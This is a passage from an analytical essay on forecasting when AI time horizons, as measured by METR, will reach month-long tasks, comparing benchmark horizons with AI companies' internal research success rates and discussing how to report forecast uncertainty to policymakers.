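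An attacker who can choose among many targets may need to succeed on only one task in five. On the same curve, the 20% horizon reaches 167 hours about 304 days before the 50% horizon does. At that success rate, the 36 days to spare would become a shortfall of 268 days.

These figures also show that a crossing is gradual. The predicted success rate on 167-hour tasks rises from 20% to 80% over 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months at the January pace, and the crossing date is the middle of that period.

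### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks, mostly using their published scores. Horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for tasks done through a computer's screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar pace. At 131 days per doubling, that gap corresponds to a lag of 697 to 870 days, which agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind.

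Poor tools may explain some of that gap. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, reports inaccurate mouse clicks in 75% of the failures examined. A developer could fix such a weakness quickly, so the gap might close faster than the trend suggests.

METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A difference of three orders of magnitude is ten doublings, or 3.6 years at the January pace. Month-long work is also complicated because it usually involves collaboration, whereas METR's original tasks were all self-contained. METR points out that a three-year horizon could mean doing a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager or with none, and no existing task resolves this ambiguity.

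For some work, task length is a poor way to define the target. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate AI output on more than 6,000 kinds of tasks from the US government's list of occupations. The researchers kept only tasks with a substantial text component for which GPT-4 estimated a time saving of at least 10%. An output counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

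Success hardly depended on task length. Making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points from an average of 60%. The slope is 0.08 per doubling of task length, compared with about 0.6 on METR's tasks. With a slope that flat, raising success from 50% to 80% is equivalent to 17 doublings of task length, a factor of more than 100,000. A planner would do better to forecast the success rate directly. Mertens and colleagues found that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so raising success from 50% to 80% would take about three to four years.

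They describe this pattern as a rising tide and argue that it gives governments time to adapt, because workers would see AI improve gradually across many tasks. However, a gradual rise has no obvious moment that would trigger a response. Their data end in the third quarter of 2025, before the apparent speed-up in AI research, but they consider their 2030 projections an upper bound because growth could slow.

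### Benchmark tasks and work inside AI companies

The largest published doubts about the target come from Naam's comparison with real research work. The ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google used the benchmark frontier on 1 September 2026. For the same models, the benchmark-based 80% horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

The OpenAI data come from *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed delegated research tasks without anyone stepping in. Those success rates allow a rough check on Naam's ratios. The horizons in the table come from drawing METR's logistic curve through each month's two rates, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

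| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | about 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio of 133 implies, so OpenAI's 80% horizon seems about the right size. But the curve has to extend well below two hours to reach it, and two points are too few to check whether the curve fits. The 50% horizon is much closer to the data. METR's measurement of about 40 hours is 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours, or 4.2 doublings.

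Naam discusses three objections that critics have raised. One is that the Epoch index may be the wrong starting point, because converting its scores into horizons adds an error that direct measurements don't have. This affects the ratios but not OpenAI's own success rates.

Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so that data from its competitors understate what the best AI can do. Naam's comparison of the same models avoids part of this problem. Still, the companies' own accounts differ. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, finds no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, while METR judged that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind that estimate, and "leading"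 allows for human supervision, so the estimate isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates.

The remaining objection is that some real tasks may be impossible, which matters most at high success rates. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, success on the possible ones would be 54% for tasks of two to four hours and 41% for tasks of four to eight hours. The same calculation would then give a 50% horizon of 3.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 33 minutes, twice as long as before. If more than 20% were impossible, even a perfect AI would have no 80% horizon.

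The kinds of tasks also changed between March and October. Researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate, which would make AI progress look faster, or they may have delegated harder tasks as agents improved, which would make it look slower. The choice of tasks can matter a lot. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only about 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. If the two kinds of task were equally long, the difference in success rates would correspond to about four doublings on a typical METR curve.

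*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from evidence about Anthropic: AI is much better at AI research than Davidson had realized and is improving faster, so full automation is closer. Davidson isn't replying to Naam, and both could be partly right. AI may do poorly on many delegated tasks and still speed up research if people give it the right ones.

### Why a growing gap is worse than a constant one

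If horizons at work are always 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons, a planner can correct every forecast by adding the time for about five doublings, which is 661 days at the January pace. If workplace horizons grow more slowly than benchmark horizons, the gap is larger for each later target, and no single correction works.

OpenAI's agents would need 9.3 doublings to go from an 80% horizon of 16 minutes to one of 167 hours. If their gap to METR's trend stayed constant, each doubling would take about 110 days, and they would get there in mid-2029. At one doubling every 19 months, they would get there in 2041. For the 50% horizon, the two assumptions give much closer dates, late summer 2028 and spring 2029.

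The 2041 date extends a trend between two uncertain points by more than 14 years, so it isn't a serious forecast, but it shows why the growth of the gap matters more than its present size. If the gap is growing, a planner has to forecast two growth rates, and the workplace record is only months long. Naam argues from OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October that the gap is growing.

METR found examples of both patterns when it studied different domains. Horizons for computer use grew about as fast as those for software, but the horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months. METR doesn't know which pattern applies to the gap between benchmarks and real work. A closing gap would be the most dangerous for a planner who had counted on the gap, because the capability would arrive earlier than the corrected forecast.

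OpenAI's 80% horizon also falls within the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes on METR's tasks. If OpenAI's research tasks behave the same way, a ratio of 33 exaggerates the difference in ability, and the horizon could pass quickly from 16 to 30 minutes once it starts to rise.

### How to report the forecast

The Bank of England began using fan charts in 1996 to show the uncertainty in its inflation forecasts. The charts have shaded bands that spread out from the latest data, darkest in the middle. In the Bank's later version, inflation should fall within the darkest band 30 times out of 100 and within the whole fan 90 times out of 100. The Bank based the fan's width on its past forecast errors, and its policy committee could adjust that width. The fan could be lopsided if the committee saw more risk on one side.

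A fan chart would suit the time horizon, but planners would have to read it horizontally, because they need the range of dates for a given level rather than the range of levels on a given date. A forecast should therefore state the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the date when the trend reaches the target, along with any chance that it never does.

The smooth shading can also hide where the width comes from. In the January 2026 forecast, most of the width comes from the choice between fitting periods, but a reader who sees only one fan can't tell. Forecasters should show the results for each curve and each fitting period next to the combined range, so that readers can apply their own weights, and should list what the range leaves out. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024 and recommended dropping fan charts, partly because they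 added little to what the Bank could explain more directly.

The Bank's fan charts also depended on a stated path for interest rates. AI forecasts similarly need to state how they assume companies and governments will respond, because a response can change the crossing date. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. If a slowdown lengthened each of the last three doublings from 131 to 196 days, the lead time would increase by 195 days. Sarma and colleagues argue that officials have underused forecasts partly because a probability alone doesn't show how their decisions would change it. They recommend forecasts that compare the outcomes of different policies.

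A planner also needs to know how long a response can take before the forecast stops being informative. With equal weight on the three fits, a response that takes up to 322 days has at least a 90% chance of finishing in time, and one that takes more than 962 days has at most a 10% chance. If a response takes between about 11 and 32 months, the time-horizon forecast can't clearly show whether it would finish in time. That range is wider for more distant targets.

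Finally, forecasters should state which new measurement would change the forecast, and when. The three fits predicted horizons of about 12, 9 and 8 hours for 6 March 2026, the last day to start an 18-month response under the central forecast. METR published a result for Claude Opus 4.6 two weeks earlier, but its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours included all three predictions, so anyone who waited for a clear answer would have missed the deadline.

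### Do wide intervals invite inaction?

A range from late 2026 to late 2028 may seem to justify waiting. Officials have many urgent problems, and a forecaster who admits the date could be years away gives them a reason to work on something else. A single confident date might prompt more action, even if it is less honest.

If the median stays the same, a wider interval makes early dates more likely. Including all three fits moved the 10th percentile from May 2027 to December 2026, while the median moved by only a few days. A planner who wants a 90% chance of being ready in time therefore has to start about four and a half months earlier or find a faster response. Sarma and colleagues add that defense planners don't wait for agreement on the probability of a crisis before preparing for it. They treat the chance of very early arrival as a reason for urgency.

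This reply works best when preparing early is inexpensive relative to the harm of being late. It is weaker for costly measures, because the same wide interval makes them more likely to sit unused for years. A planner can reduce that risk by dividing the response into stages. Suppose 12 of the 18 months are for drafting and consultation, which cost little, and the last six are for expensive measures. The planner could start drafting at once and wait for a trigger before starting the expensive measures. Allowing for METR's 66-day delay, that trigger would be a horizon of about 45 hours if the horizon doubles every 131 days, or 24 hours if it doubles every 89 days.

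### The same forecast, reported badly and well

A misleading summary of the January 2026 forecast could use nothing but figures from the calculations above:

> AI will be able to do a month of human work by 6 September 2027, give or take six months. An 18-month program that starts now will finish in time.

The first sentence turns half of a set of software and research tasks into human work in general, and its range covers only one fitting period. The second relies on a margin of 36 days that has a substantial chance of vanishing. A better summary is longer:

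> This forecast, made on 29 January 2026, assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The median date for a public AI model to reach a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, on tasks like METR's, is September 2027, with a 10% chance of it happening before mid-December 2026 and a 10% chance of it happening after mid-September 2028. These percentiles give equal weight to METR's fits since 2024, 2023 and 2019, which separately give February 2027, September 2027 and July 2028. In the fit since 2023, the date moves to May 2027 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and to February 2028 if each takes 10% more. The range leaves out those changes in the curve, a possible ceiling, the use of models before their release, and errors shared by all the human task times, which could move the date by five months either way. An 80% horizon of the same length would come about ten months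 later. If real work requires horizons ten times longer than the test tasks do, the date would be 14 months later. An 18-month response that starts on the forecast date has about a 56% chance of finishing in time, but the forecast is too uncertain to show clearly whether responses of between 11 and 32 months would be in time. For late November 2026, the three fits predict horizons of 92, 37 and 19 hours. A reliable measurement above about 58 hours would favor the earliest date, and one below about 27 hours would favor the latest.
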